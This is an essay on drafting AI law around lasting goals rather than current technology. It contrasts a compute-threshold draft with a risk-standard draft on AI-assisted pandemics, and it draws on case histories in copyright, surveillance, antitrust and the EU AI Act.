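# Evergreen law: writing AI regulation around goals that outlast the technology

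## What it means to write a law around a lasting goal

Goal-based law derives its scope or duties from a lasting aim, or from a harm the legislature wants to prevent, rather than from the state of a technology when the law passes. A statute that forbids poisoning a river is goal-based, but one that requires factories to fit a particular type of filter is not, even if its only purpose is clean water. The choice matters most when the technology changes quickly, as with artificial intelligence (AI). The systems legislators describe today may look quite different by the time a court first reads the statute.

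The approach is also called "evergreen" or "future-proof" law, though neither label is ideal. In a contract, an evergreen clause renews the agreement automatically unless one party gives notice, whereas an evergreen statute is written in the hope that its wording will still fit the world in twenty years. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, observes that the daily calls to "future proof the law" typically end in a new statute against a specific technological threat, which is nearly the opposite of a law built on a lasting goal.

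### The pacing problem

The case for writing law around a lasting goal starts from the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation."

Part of the reason is that statutes are hard to amend. Changing the text requires assembling a majority again, and every party to the original bargain is free to reopen it. An essay in Lawfare also describes statutes as "sticky": businesses adjust to a new act, compliance regimes grow up around it and gain their own supporters, and inertia then keeps even a badly designed law in place.

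*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) collects examples. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 required the police to get a warrant for unread email that had sat on a server for less than 180 days, but let them get older email with an administrative subpoena, which is easier to obtain. That made some sense when people downloaded their mail and deleted it from the server. Then storage became cheap and people stopped deleting their mail, so the act protected less of it even though the text hadn't changed. In 2010 a federal appeals court held the provision unconstitutional so far as it let the government read email without a warrant. The Audio Home Recording Act was obsolete less than six years after it passed. Its drafters did not foresee that people would play music on computers, and they excluded recordings on hard drives, so the act did not cover MP3 players.

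Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems is a less tidy case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the legislature spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the law before passing a replacement on May 9, 2026. The governor signed the new act on May 14, as the startup advocacy group Engine reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), so the original was replaced before its delayed start date of June 30. Amendment was slow, but it is hard to blame changes in technology. The old act contained no computing threshold that could become outdated, and the new one mostly replaces broad governance duties with narrower disclosures, explanations and rights of correction. The dispute seems to have been about how much to demand of companies, which no drafting technique would have resolved. Legislatures can also act before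 AI laws take full effect. The law firm Cooley, in *State AI Laws* (2026), found that many such laws had been significantly changed or delayed as compliance deadlines approached.

Some scholars think the complaint is overdone. In their coursebook *Technology Law* (2025), Crootof and Ard point out that the legal system accommodates most innovations "with little fuss", and that writers who look only at the spectacular failures get a skewed picture. Nobody asks, for example, whether last year's speed limit applies to this year's Honda Civic. That seems right, and the example suggests why some laws last. A speed limit sets a specific number, but it still works for every new model because all cars have a speed, and speed is closely tied to what kills people. The 180-day rule, by contrast, depended on a habit of email users.

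Another way to reduce the mismatch is to slow the technology down. In a letter dated September 4, 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) called on the companies to agree on a pace of development. They wrote that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their laws had already been enacted, but they evidently did not expect those laws to be enough on their own.

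### Two drafts of the same law

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI from helping someone start a pandemic. Two invented drafts show the choice it faces.

> Draft A: A developer that trains an AI model using more than 10^26 operations must, before releasing it, test whether the model helps people make any pathogen listed in Schedule 1.

> Draft B: No one may release an AI model that creates a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a mass-casualty pandemic.

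The "operations" in Draft A are the individual arithmetic steps, or FLOP, that computers perform while training a model, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A developer can tell from its own training records whether the law applies to it, and an inspector can check the same records. A developer that has run the tests has complied. However, the 10^26 threshold and the list of pathogens both reflect the facts of a particular year. If developers find a way to reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing, or if concern shifts to a pathogen that isn't on the list, Draft A will remain in force but no longer serve its purpose.

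Draft B contains neither fact, so it covers small models as well as large ones, and viruses that do not exist yet as well as smallpox. But a developer cannot tell from the text what it has to do, because the draft does not specify how much risk is material or who must be able to foresee it. A court may settle these questions only years later, possibly after a pandemic has caused the deaths the law was meant to prevent. Meanwhile, a cautious firm may hold back a useful medical model, and a reckless one will look for an expert to testify that the risk was remote.

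Both drafts resemble real bills. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Critics feared that, without a way to update that threshold, the bill would eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. The other draft resembles New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers of large models from deploying one that posed an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

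### The parts of a statute

A regulatory statute has several parts that age separately, so classifying whole laws as durable or perishable is too coarse.

| Part | What it settles | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the law is for | Preventing AI-assisted pandemics | The same |
| Scope | Whom and what it covers | Models above 10^26 operations | Any AI model |
| Duty | What they must do or avoid | Test against a list of pathogens | Not release a model that creates the risk |
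| Trigger | When the duty applies | Before any release | At release, if the risk is foreseeable and material |
| Enforcement | How officials detect and prove a breach | Inspect training records and test reports | Prove the risk in court |
| Revision | How the law changes | Somebody amends the number or the list | The wording can stand while courts develop its meaning |

A drafter can make different choices in different rows, as SB 1047 did. Its scope depended on computing power and cost, but its central duty was to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm" (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). That duty could have kept its meaning for decades. It would not have helped much if the scope had become outdated, because the developer of a model outside the scope has no duty, however well the duty is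 worded. A law with the reverse combination, requiring models of every size to pass tests against Draft A's list, would burden hobbyists and still miss the unlisted virus.

A single clause can combine triggers that will outlast the technology with triggers that depend on it. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that the California and New York bills of mid-2025 both required developers to report certain safety incidents. An incident counted if a model caused more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, thresholds that will still be understood in 2050, apart from inflation. It also counted if an outsider gained access to the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. This second trigger makes sense only if AI systems still consist of stored numbers that someone can steal.

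Technical assumptions are easiest to overlook in enforcement, since the text of the law may not mention them. Crootof and Ard observe that much US firearms law depends on the government's ability to control, or at least record, the point of sale. When someone prints a gun at home, there is no sale for officials to control or record, so they can lose their means of enforcement even if the law's goal and prohibition are still sound.

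Even Draft B is not free of technology, because it applies to "AI models" and somebody has to define those. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on such definitions, describes how the release of ChatGPT in 2022 affected them. Drafters whose definitions described what AI systems can do began modifying them to make sure they covered the new chatbots and image generators. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US federal bill of 2019, had defined its subject as an "automated decision system", whatever technique the system used, and needed no such change. This example is only suggestive, because Congress never enacted the bill and so no company had a reason to argue in court that its product fell outside the definition.

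A way to revise a law can do much to make up for wording that goes out of date. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, much as SB 1047 had, but it let the state attorney general adopt another measure, such as development cost or benchmark performance. Sean Camacho, a Colorado legislator, argues in *Legislating at the speed of artificial intelligence* (2026) for laws "honest about their limits, open to revision". The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses goes further. She holds that drafting techniques alone are ineffective once the technology changes, and that the aim should be a legal system that keeps treating different technologies fairly, whatever the wording of any one act. If she is right, a Draft A with a diligent body to update it could outlast a Draft B that judges have misread and nobody can amend.

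### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers would call Draft A a set of rules and Draft B a standard. A rule fixes in advance what the law requires ("55 miles an hour"), and a standard leaves that for someone to judge later ("reasonable speed"). Whether a law is a rule or a standard is separate from whether it is specific to a technology, so goal-based law doesn't simply mean standards. Crootof and Ard treat the first as a choice about a law's form and the second as a choice about its content. For example, a town's ban on noise above 50 decibels at night is a rule that mentions no technology, while an order telling leaf blower users to "exercise courtesy" is a standard about one machine.

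The drafts can mix these features in the same way. If Draft B defined "mass-casualty" as more than 100 deaths, it would become more rule-like without becoming more technical. If Draft A told developers above 10^26 operations to take "reasonable care", it would become a standard that applies only above a technical threshold. In practice, technical criteria and rules do tend to go together. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people who want a technical criterion usually want it for ease of administration, and because technical specifications tend to be numerical.

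A law can also be more or less specific about what it covers. Crootof and Ard imagine a park rule that could prohibit AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each version will outlast the one before it but is vaguer about what visitors may do. A law on models that can design or modify viruses, for example, would fall between Drafts A and B.

Draft A's figure of 10^26 operations is a technical proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the danger the law is meant to address. Legislators use it because they can't directly measure how much a model contributes to pandemic risk, but they can get a count of operations from records. LawAI, a legal research organisation, said in its comments on a draft Californian report about frontier models that a threshold should set a clear, measurable and verifiable bar that correlates with the risk. It added that any threshold will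 inevitably become obsolete, so drafters should make updating quick and easy from the start. Draft A's list of pathogens is also a proxy. It stands in for "organisms that could kill a great many people", and it is only as good as the knowledge of whoever compiled it.

A law that relies on a proxy can be over-inclusive, catching cases that do not pose the danger, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. Wang and colleagues give climate modelling as an example of benign work that a compute threshold might cover. Under Draft A, developers of such a climate model would have to test whether it gives advice on smallpox. A small model trained only on viral genomes could be far more dangerous and still fall well below the threshold. We can call 10^26 too high or too low only by reference to a purpose, stated or understood, so even the most technical statute depends on a goal.

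A law can also become more under-inclusive as people change their behavior to avoid it. According to Wang and colleagues, European legislation on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers stayed outside the rules by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. They got the commercial traits they wanted, but the new plants may have been no safer. A developer could likewise avoid Draft A by stopping training at just under 10^26 operations.

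Draft B has no such line to stop short of. Its wording fits its purpose almost perfectly because it more or less restates that purpose, but the mismatch returns when people apply it. A strict reader might take "contributing to" a pandemic to cover any model that explains virology clearly to students, while a lenient reader might excuse everything short of a complete recipe.

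## Reasoning from what will not change

The choice between Draft A and Draft B is partly a bet on which facts will still hold when a court reads the law. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave companies advice about such bets at a Las Vegas conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business, in a talk that GeekWire covered on November 29, 2012. ITPro's *AWS Re:Invent* reports that he answered questions from Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, in the closing session.

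Bezos said that people often asked him what would change in the next ten years but almost never asked what would stay the same. He thought the second question mattered more because "you can build a business strategy around the things that are stable in time" (transcript in Factual Fiction's *Blue Origin*). He gave the example of retail, where customers want low prices, fast delivery and a vast selection. He could not imagine a customer telling him in ten years that they loved Amazon but wished it delivered more slowly. He repeated the advice in 2019 and added that a company that plans around its competitors has to change its strategy all the time (Business Insider, 2019). *As Amazon pours billions into AI, Jeff Bezos says the real edge* (Umoh, 2026) describes the same three constants behind Amazon's recent investments, including its custom AI chips.

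The argument for goal-based law runs along similar lines. It has four premises:

1. Forecasts of the technology are unreliable, so a law that depends on one will probably go out of date.
2. Some goals are stable.
3. Legislators can attach a law to a stable goal without naming the technology.
4. A law written that way will prevent the harm.

Amazon's experience is relevant to the claims about forecasts and stable goals. It offers little support for the other two claims, since Amazon never had to write "low prices" as a rule that outsiders must follow or be fined. Pandemic prevention is a useful test because few goals are more favorable to the argument, so a premise that is weak there is probably weaker elsewhere.

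### Forecasting the technology

In *A Moving Target* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht explains why forecasts of AI fail. He wrote it just after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht welcomed that result, but he thought the debate had neglected when it is too early to regulate a fast-moving technology. He says the drafters of the EU AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the technical approach then in use, and then found that developers had moved on.

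When Leicht wrote, the field seemed headed for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Developers would train them largely by trial and error and let them use a lot of computing power while they worked. A legislature that believed this forecast might have judged a system's importance by how much computing power it used while working, and planned for job losses to arrive one sector at a time. Leicht points out that these approaches do not carry over even to closely related systems, such as ones that learn mainly by playing against themselves.

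He then asks whether anyone could see the next shift coming. An observer could track where the computing power goes, but the best chips are good at almost everything, and owners can divide a large cluster and rent out the parts. Public data on chips would not have revealed the turn to "reasoning" models, which use more computing on each answer. Research papers are an uneven guide, because outsiders sometimes learn of a breakthrough only once it is in a product. The remaining option is to wait for effects on jobs, growth or safety, which works if those effects build gradually. However, a system might remain just short of some dangerous ability for months until a minor improvement gives it that ability, and by then the law may be too late.

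Waiting for the effect before regulating is even worse with pandemics, because the effect would be a pandemic. Draft A's threshold and list are both forecasts of this kind. The problem also extends beyond statutes. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that policymakers designed many regulatory tools with predictive AI in mind, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools failed when generative AI arrived.

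The claim about forecasts therefore looks sound, but it only justifies keeping technical detail out of text that is hard to change. Drafters can still use it elsewhere, since they don't need to know what AI will look like in 2040 if somebody will revise the details in 2028.

### What is stable about a pandemic

There are several grounds for calling a goal "stable", some much safer than others. The safest is that the values behind it will not change. People do not want to die in a pandemic, for example, and it is hard to imagine that changing by 2050. Bezos said that finding his own constants takes little research and "you can just write the answers down", which seems right for values of this kind.

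For a lawyer, though, the ease is a reason for caution. In *The Slogans and Goals of Antitrust Law*, Hovenkamp (2023) distinguishes slogans from goals. People broadly agree with a slogan because it does not identify the conduct it condemns, whereas a goal gives them common criteria for deciding whether someone has met it. "Prevent pandemics" is a slogan in this sense until the legislature says how many deaths count and what it means to contribute to them.

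Other claims are about causes. A pandemic needs a transmissible agent, and an outbreak keeps growing only while each infected person infects more than one other on average, a number epidemiologists call R. If R is 3 at the start of an outbreak, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections (the general formula is 1 − 1/R) will make the outbreak shrink, whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Lawmakers can rely on this arithmetic to fund ventilation or protective masks without assuming anything about AI. They still need to word the law carefully, because an organism that spread through soil and crops could kill as many people as a pandemic without meeting a definition based on human-to-human spread.

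Claims about bottlenecks are the ones to worry about, because technology can remove a bottleneck that looks as permanent as the biology. Suppose that making a dangerous virus takes trained people, a laboratory and DNA from a commercial supplier, and that a legislature therefore regulates the laboratories and suppliers. Who can make the virus still depends on the price of equipment, on skills that are hard to learn from a book, and on how far software can replace those skills. If a benchtop machine could print the DNA, there might be no order for a supplier to check, just as a gun printed at home leaves no sale to record. Bezos described a similar change in business in his 2012 talk. He said companies had once done best to put 30% of their effort into a product and 70% into "shouting about" it, but the proportions had since flipped.

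Another objection to choosing the goal in advance is that legislators may not know what to protect people from. Bronwyn Howell, interviewed in AEI's *Regulating AI*, says that precaution presumes we know which harms we are looking for. With a new medicine, the people who might suffer are fairly obviously those who take it, and earlier testing gives some idea of a safe dose. Pandemic prevention meets this condition, since the harm is familiar even if the route to it is not. But a statute about pandemics doesn't protect people from dangers that nobody has identified yet.

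### Attaching a law to the goal

It is hard to keep assumptions about technology out of a statute, because ordinary words can contain them. An essay in JOLT Digest, an online publication of a Harvard law journal, gives the example of a US rule that requires the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles so that other traffic can see it. Self-driving trucks still need to be visible when they stop, but they have no driver to put out the triangles. The essay suggests that compliance could mean paying someone to ride along and do it. Requiring warning lights on the truck itself would serve the same goal, but regulators had not approved that change when the essay appeared.

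The word "release" in Draft B assumes that a developer keeps a model in-house and later makes it available to others, though like "driver" it doesn't look like a technical term. A company that used a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory might never release it. Leicht finds a similar weakness in liability, even though it seems about as general as a legal rule can be. Courts can assign responsibility fairly easily when a person uses a tool, but much less easily when an AI agent has chosen the steps itself.

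So legislators can base a law on pandemic prevention without naming a kind of AI model, but they probably can't avoid every assumption about who acts and when. Draft B would last longer if it covered anyone who develops, uses or supplies a model, but it would then apply to many more people.

### Is such a law too thin?

Leicht mainly objects to the idea that a law written this way will prevent the harm. He favors several measures that don't depend on the technical approach, which he calls the "paradigm", including whistleblower protections, reporting requirements, safety and security protocols, and outside evaluations. But he doesn't think they scale up to the largest problems, because a policy that avoids the technical details cannot also fit the particular needs of whatever advanced AI turns out to be. He also has doubts about conditional clauses, and concludes that nobody yet knows enough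 to regulate AI comprehensively.

Leicht also objects on political grounds that advocates who call AI the riskiest thing ever to happen and then ask for minimal provisions give a legislator little to campaign on. He concedes that some supporters will prefer a small request, but he thinks anyone willing to champion the issue wants a solution as well as a warning.

Draft B bans a whole class of dangerous releases, but it is thin in the sense that matters to Leicht, because it leaves the developer, and later the court, to supply the technical knowledge that the legislature lacked.

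The best reply is that a thin statute can be part of a detailed system of rules. The legislature sets the goal, and another body works out the details and keeps revising them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed one such scheme, called "regulatory markets", with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *AI safety and governance*, Hadfield describes how licensed private companies would devise ways to align AI systems with goals that the public sets democratically. Leicht himself supplies part of the reply when he says that transparency measures help policymakers see which paradigm they are in. A thin law passed now could produce the information that a more detailed rule will need.

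Pandemics allow a further reply, because much of the protection acts on the virus rather than on the AI model, and the arithmetic of R is the same whatever software the attacker used. Leicht himself lists "societal resilience" among the things governments can usefully work on now. This reply is much weaker where the danger lies in the AI system itself. If AI systems improve themselves without supervision, for example, there may be no virus, laboratory or supplier for a law to act on instead.

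The objection partly holds even for pandemics. Whoever writes the detail can't foresee the next paradigm any better than the legislature can. An agency that takes six months to change a rule is faster than a legislature that takes three years, but both are too late if the dangerous ability appears overnight.

### A firm can change its mind

Bezos advised finding what is stable, but he didn't want everything fixed. Om.co's *Tips on innovation enterprenuership from Jeff Bezos* reports him telling entrepreneurs to be stubborn about the vision but flexible about tactics. Amazon needed that flexibility itself. Its business for outside sellers, Marketplace, followed two failed attempts called Auctions and zShops, as Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) recounts. Customers presumably wanted a wide selection throughout,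 but Amazon's first two ways of providing it failed.

In a letter reproduced in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos calls many business decisions reversible "two-way doors" and asks of them, "so what if you're wrong?" A statute is closer to what he calls a one-way door, a decision that is nearly irreversible. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* notes that Congress last passed comprehensive technology legislation 30 years ago. The article adds that a crisis can push Congress to act, as the spending laws passed during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But here that crisis might be the pandemic the law was supposed to prevent.

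A statute also binds people who had no part in choosing the strategy. Amazon's shareholders bear much of the loss if the company bets on the wrong kind of warehouse, but a legislature that writes Draft B too broadly may leave patients without a medicine that a withheld model would have helped find.

Amazon also learns quickly whether it has made a mistake, because customers stop buying. Legislators get hardly any such evidence about a law against rare disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 1% a year and that a good law would halve it. The chance of ten years without such a pandemic is about 90% without the law and 95% with it, so legislators would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the law worked.

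### When stable goals conflict

Low prices and fast delivery are both stable goals, but they conflict because it usually costs more to deliver a parcel tomorrow than next week. Amazon has to balance them, and it can change that balance when better warehouses make fast delivery cheaper, even though customers still want the same things.

Pandemic prevention conflicts with medical research in the same way. A filter that stops an AI model from answering dangerous questions about viruses might also block one legitimate question in five. A legislature might reasonably accept some extra danger to spare researchers that burden. If engineers then build a filter that blocks only one legitimate question in a thousand, accepting the same danger starts to look reckless. The harm from restrictions can also grow. If AI models became able to design a vaccine in a week, restricting them could lead to far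 more deaths than it does today.

Draft B gives a court little help with any of this. It names only one goal, so the court would have to balance that goal against the other through its reading of the word "material". A legislature could name both goals, but that would not settle how much of one to give up for the other. Fixing that tradeoff in the statute would again rely on a prediction about the technology.

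### Old words, new goal

A statute's words can also stay the same while judges change their view of what it is for. A 96-word section of the Sherman Act of 1890, the core of US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Prosecutions under the act still produced $3.4 billion in criminal fines between 2012 and 2014, according to *Present at Antitrust's Creation* (2016), a note in the Yale Law Journal.

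Its purpose has been less steady. The Supreme Court at first claimed to apply the ban to every restraint of trade, and later limited it to unreasonable ones. By the mid-twentieth century, courts were reading the act as protection for small producers. In the Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand cited Congress's concern for "the helplessness of the individual" before great concentrations of capital. In the Von's Grocery case, the Supreme Court described the purpose as keeping many small competitors in business. In 1966 Robert Bork, then a Yale professor, argued that Congress had wanted courts to consider only what we now call consumer welfare. The Supreme Court adopted that view in 1979. A merger that lowers prices but drives small shops out of business could be unlawful under the older reading and welcome under the newer one.

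Historians and lawyers disagree about how new the goal was. *Present at Antitrust's Creation* defends the modern reading, drawing on thirteen state statutes and five state constitutional provisions from the same years, most of which targeted combinations that raised prices by restricting supply. *Original Intent and the Sherman Antitrust Act* (1993) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that Congress appeared to reject consumer welfare and cared more about producers. Hovenkamp writes that neither the antitrust statutes nor their legislative history mentions "welfare", but that courts were asking about output and prices from the start, which makes the change look smaller.

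Even the goal's new name was ambiguous. Hovenkamp notes that "consumer welfare" has two definitions, and that Bork saw gains in consumer welfare from conduct that cut output and raised prices. Not all officials have accepted the goal, either. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told the New York City Bar Association that ignoring antitrust law's other goals biases the law toward too little enforcement.

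The Sherman Act is an imperfect warning for Draft B because the Act's text never states a goal. A statute that states the goal of preventing pandemic deaths would leave judges less room for interpretation, but it would still leave some. A future court might decide that a model's "risk" means the deaths it could cause minus the lives its medical uses could save. That would turn a law against pandemics into a law about total deaths. A drafter who anticipated this reading could rule it out in a sentence.

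## Technology-neutral wording

Drafters who want a statute to last often start by describing what a technology does or causes instead of naming it, which lawyers call technology-neutral wording. The US Pen Register Act governs devices that record whom a person contacts. Its 1986 definition covered only devices that identified the numbers dialed on a particular telephone line. In 2001 Congress replaced that with a definition covering all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which can apply to email as well as telephones. Law professor Paul Ohm uses the two versions to contrast specific with neutral drafting in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010).

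### Three meanings of neutrality

People use "technology neutrality" for at least three ideas. The first is equal treatment, meaning that the law should not favor one technology over another that does the same job. The second is that the law should regulate effects and let the people it regulates choose the means. The third is durability, or wording that can survive changes in the technology. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that advocates used the term in different senses, and asked whether neutrality was as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) treats freedom to choose the means as part of equal treatment, and adds a principle that the state should not steer innovation.

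"Technology-neutral" can mean that a law treats technologies alike or that its wording still applies as technology changes, and a law can be neutral in only one of these senses. A tax exemption for "any vehicle without a combustion engine" could keep its meaning for decades, but it favors some technologies. A law could also list every current payment method and treat them all alike, but it would be out of date once someone invented another.

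Two groups can both demand technology neutrality and want different laws. In the debates over the EU's AI Act, industry groups tended to mean room for new products, while civil society groups wanted a law that would keep protecting people. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, concludes that neutrality is most useful as advice to legislators about how abstract to make their text, a sense of the term close to durability.

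### Neutral words without a goal

Neutral wording can last without serving any clear goal. A 2002 EU directive defined an electronic communications network as, roughly, any system that carries signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information they contain. Meyers and colleagues report that this definition has covered many later technologies. But a legislature could use the same definition in a law that taxes networks, subsidizes them or lets the police tap them.

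A lasting goal can also produce a technology-specific rule. A legislature that wants fewer deaths in house fires can require a smoke alarm in every bedroom. The goal will outlast the smoke alarm, but the rule may still be good because a landlord can understand it and an inspector can check compliance in a minute.

SCL's *The ‘Future-proof’ Communications Bill* (2009), a comment on plans for British legislation, sensibly puts enduring principles before technology-neutral wording. Future-proofing assumes that a law can rest on such principles, and drafters can't apply them in neutral words until someone has identified them.

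When a law's purpose is known, courts can apply it to new technology even if nobody wrote its wording to be neutral. Ronald Leenes, a professor at Tilburg University, describes how the Dutch Supreme Court applied a much older property provision to electricity. The court reasoned that the provision was meant to protect an owner's assets. It found that electricity, like other assets, has some value and is something people can control, transfer and accumulate. The risk is that people may not learn what a law forbids until a judge has decided the law's purpose.

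### The case for neutrality, and its costs

Ohm identifies three arguments for technology-neutral drafting. It treats like cases alike, covers new technologies, and accommodates legislatures that struggle to keep up.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gave supporters of technology-neutral wording a good example. On the usual reading of the act, the National Security Agency faced significant procedural hurdles when monitoring a foreigner abroad whose messages traveled by fiber-optic cable, but almost none if they traveled by satellite. The director of national intelligence told Congress there was no reason to tie the nation's security to "a snapshot of outdated technology". In 2008 Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets.

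Ohm thinks all three arguments fail for surveillance law. Consistency is a mistake if one technology threatens privacy more than another, and the 2008 standard will also apply to future means of communication that expose far more about people. Neutral drafting can trade under-inclusion for over-inclusion. A US anti-hacking law defines "computer" so broadly that a federal appeals court read it in 2005 as covering every iPod and cell tower. On the limits of legislatures, Ohm argues that a law that never goes out of date gives them no occasion to revisit the subject. He calls technology-specific law a "technology sunset" because it expires when the technology changes, and the agency then has to ask for new powers.

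That argument depends on what the law allows by default when its wording doesn't cover a new technology. If the law forbids wiretapping except where Congress has allowed it, an agency with a new device has to ask Congress. But if the outdated text is itself the restriction, the agency can use the device without asking. Most laws on AI developers are of this second kind. A developer whose new model falls outside Draft A has no reason to go to the legislature, so the sunset would end the protection without prompting a debate.

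Koops describes a trade-off between wording that lasts and wording that makes people's legal position clear. The right balance depends on the goal of the law, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need legal certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. He suggests dividing the rules between levels of legislation, or mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically.

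Vague rules may burden small companies more than large ones. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, point out that a company can easily understand a rule that requires a particular component. If the law states only a result, the company may have to guess which technology will achieve it. Some neutral regulations therefore give examples of technologies that qualify. This seems a good compromise, because the examples can become outdated without changing what the law requires.

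### "Now known or later developed"

The US Copyright Act of 1976 is a hard test of neutral wording because it has had decades to succeed or fail. It defines copies as physical objects that hold a work recorded "by any method now known or later developed". Congress wanted to avoid repeating a 1908 case, in which the Supreme Court held that the perforated rolls for player pianos were not copies of the music on them because people could not read them as they read sheet music. At hearings in 1965, supporters of the revision said they did not want the technology of the day to limit authors' rights.

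The technology-neutral definition of copies covered new technology as intended. In *Williams Electronics v. Artic* (1982), a company accused of copying a video game onto memory chips argued that a copy had to be intelligible to human beings, much as the piano-roll makers had. The appeals court rejected the argument, citing the definition. Courts later applied the same definition to files on hard drives, which the Audio Home Recording Act, a technology-specific addition to copyright law, failed to cover.

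Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues that neutrality is often self-defeating, and that copyright law has needed many revisions while treating equivalent technologies inconsistently. Two television cases may illustrate the inconsistency. In 2008 a federal appeals court allowed the cable company Cablevision to run a remote video recorder that made a separate copy for each subscriber, holding that playback was not a "public" performance. Aereo built an internet television service with a separate copy and a tiny antenna for each viewer, but in 2014 the Supreme Court held that its transmissions were public. Cablevision had paid to carry the original programs and Aereo had not, which may explain the different outcomes better than the wording of the law does.

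Greenberg's alternative, "technological discrimination", mixes neutral and specific provisions. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to Greenberg, accepts much of his analysis but blames some of the errors on judges who did not apply the neutral approach faithfully. That may be a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't help drafters much, because they have to write for judges who may make the same errors.

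Craig argues in *Technological Neutrality* that true neutrality requires courts to rebalance rights as circumstances change, rather than simply extend old rights into new settings. For example, a right to control copying hardly affects someone who reads a printed book, but a computer makes a temporary copy whenever it displays a book. The same legal wording can therefore give the copyright owner much more control when people read on a computer.

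Generative AI exposed an assumption in another part of the act. The clause about later methods covers how someone records a work or makes it perceptible, not who creates it. The act protects "works of authorship" but never defines "author", presumably because nobody in 1976 thought it necessary. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture he said his AI system had made on its own. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act requires a human author. It relied partly on provisions that make no sense for a machine, such as those that base the length of copyright on the author's lifespan and pass rights to a surviving spouse.

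The court could still apply the act, so the wording did not exactly fail. Denying copyright to a machine's output seems right if copyright exists to reward people for creative effort, but less obviously so if it exists to increase the supply of new pictures. The court also left open how much a person using AI must contribute to qualify for copyright, and the phrase "later developed" doesn't settle it.

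### Drafting the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and called its definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". But the definition depended on a list of techniques in an annex, including machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list.

Most of the proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as education and law enforcement. Chatbots faced lighter transparency rules, and most other systems faced no new duties. This structure depended on each system having an intended purpose from which officials could judge its risk.

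Much of the industry and the Council, which represents the member states, then pushed for a narrower definition of AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the proposal violated neutrality by covering AI in general when the new problems came from machine learning that people could not interpret. That is an odd use of "neutrality", because a law confined to machine learning would have been more specific to one technology.

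The final text dropped the annex and closely followed a definition that governments had agreed at the OECD. The definition covers machine-based systems with some autonomy that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, whether they do so with logical rules, labeled examples or trial and error. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents. They found that most regulatory definitions descend from the OECD's work and have inherited its ambiguities.

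OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the proposal. Meyers and colleagues explain that it upset two assumptions, because ChatGPT had no single purpose and its underlying model could also run inside other companies' products. Legislators could have kept the original structure by holding the seller of each finished system responsible and classifying the system by its use. But sellers said they could not take responsibility for faults in somebody else's model, and model developers said the same about uses that other people chose.

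Legislators responded with separate rules for general-purpose AI models. All developers of these models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, also need adversarial testing, incident reporting and better security. France, Germany and Italy had opposed a two-tier scheme, insisting that the act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such".

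The new rules also made the boundary between a model and a system legally important. The act defines a general-purpose model without first clearly defining an AI model. Sun and colleagues show why the boundary can matter with a Chinese case about AlienChat, an AI application that produced obscene material. The court held the application's developers responsible because it found that their additions, not the underlying model, had elicited the material.

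### Did breaking neutrality make the act last?

A 2025 article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation argues that these departures from neutrality made the AI Act more future-proof. It examines nine policy documents, including the final act, and considers the act's scope, its ability to anticipate risk and its enforcement.

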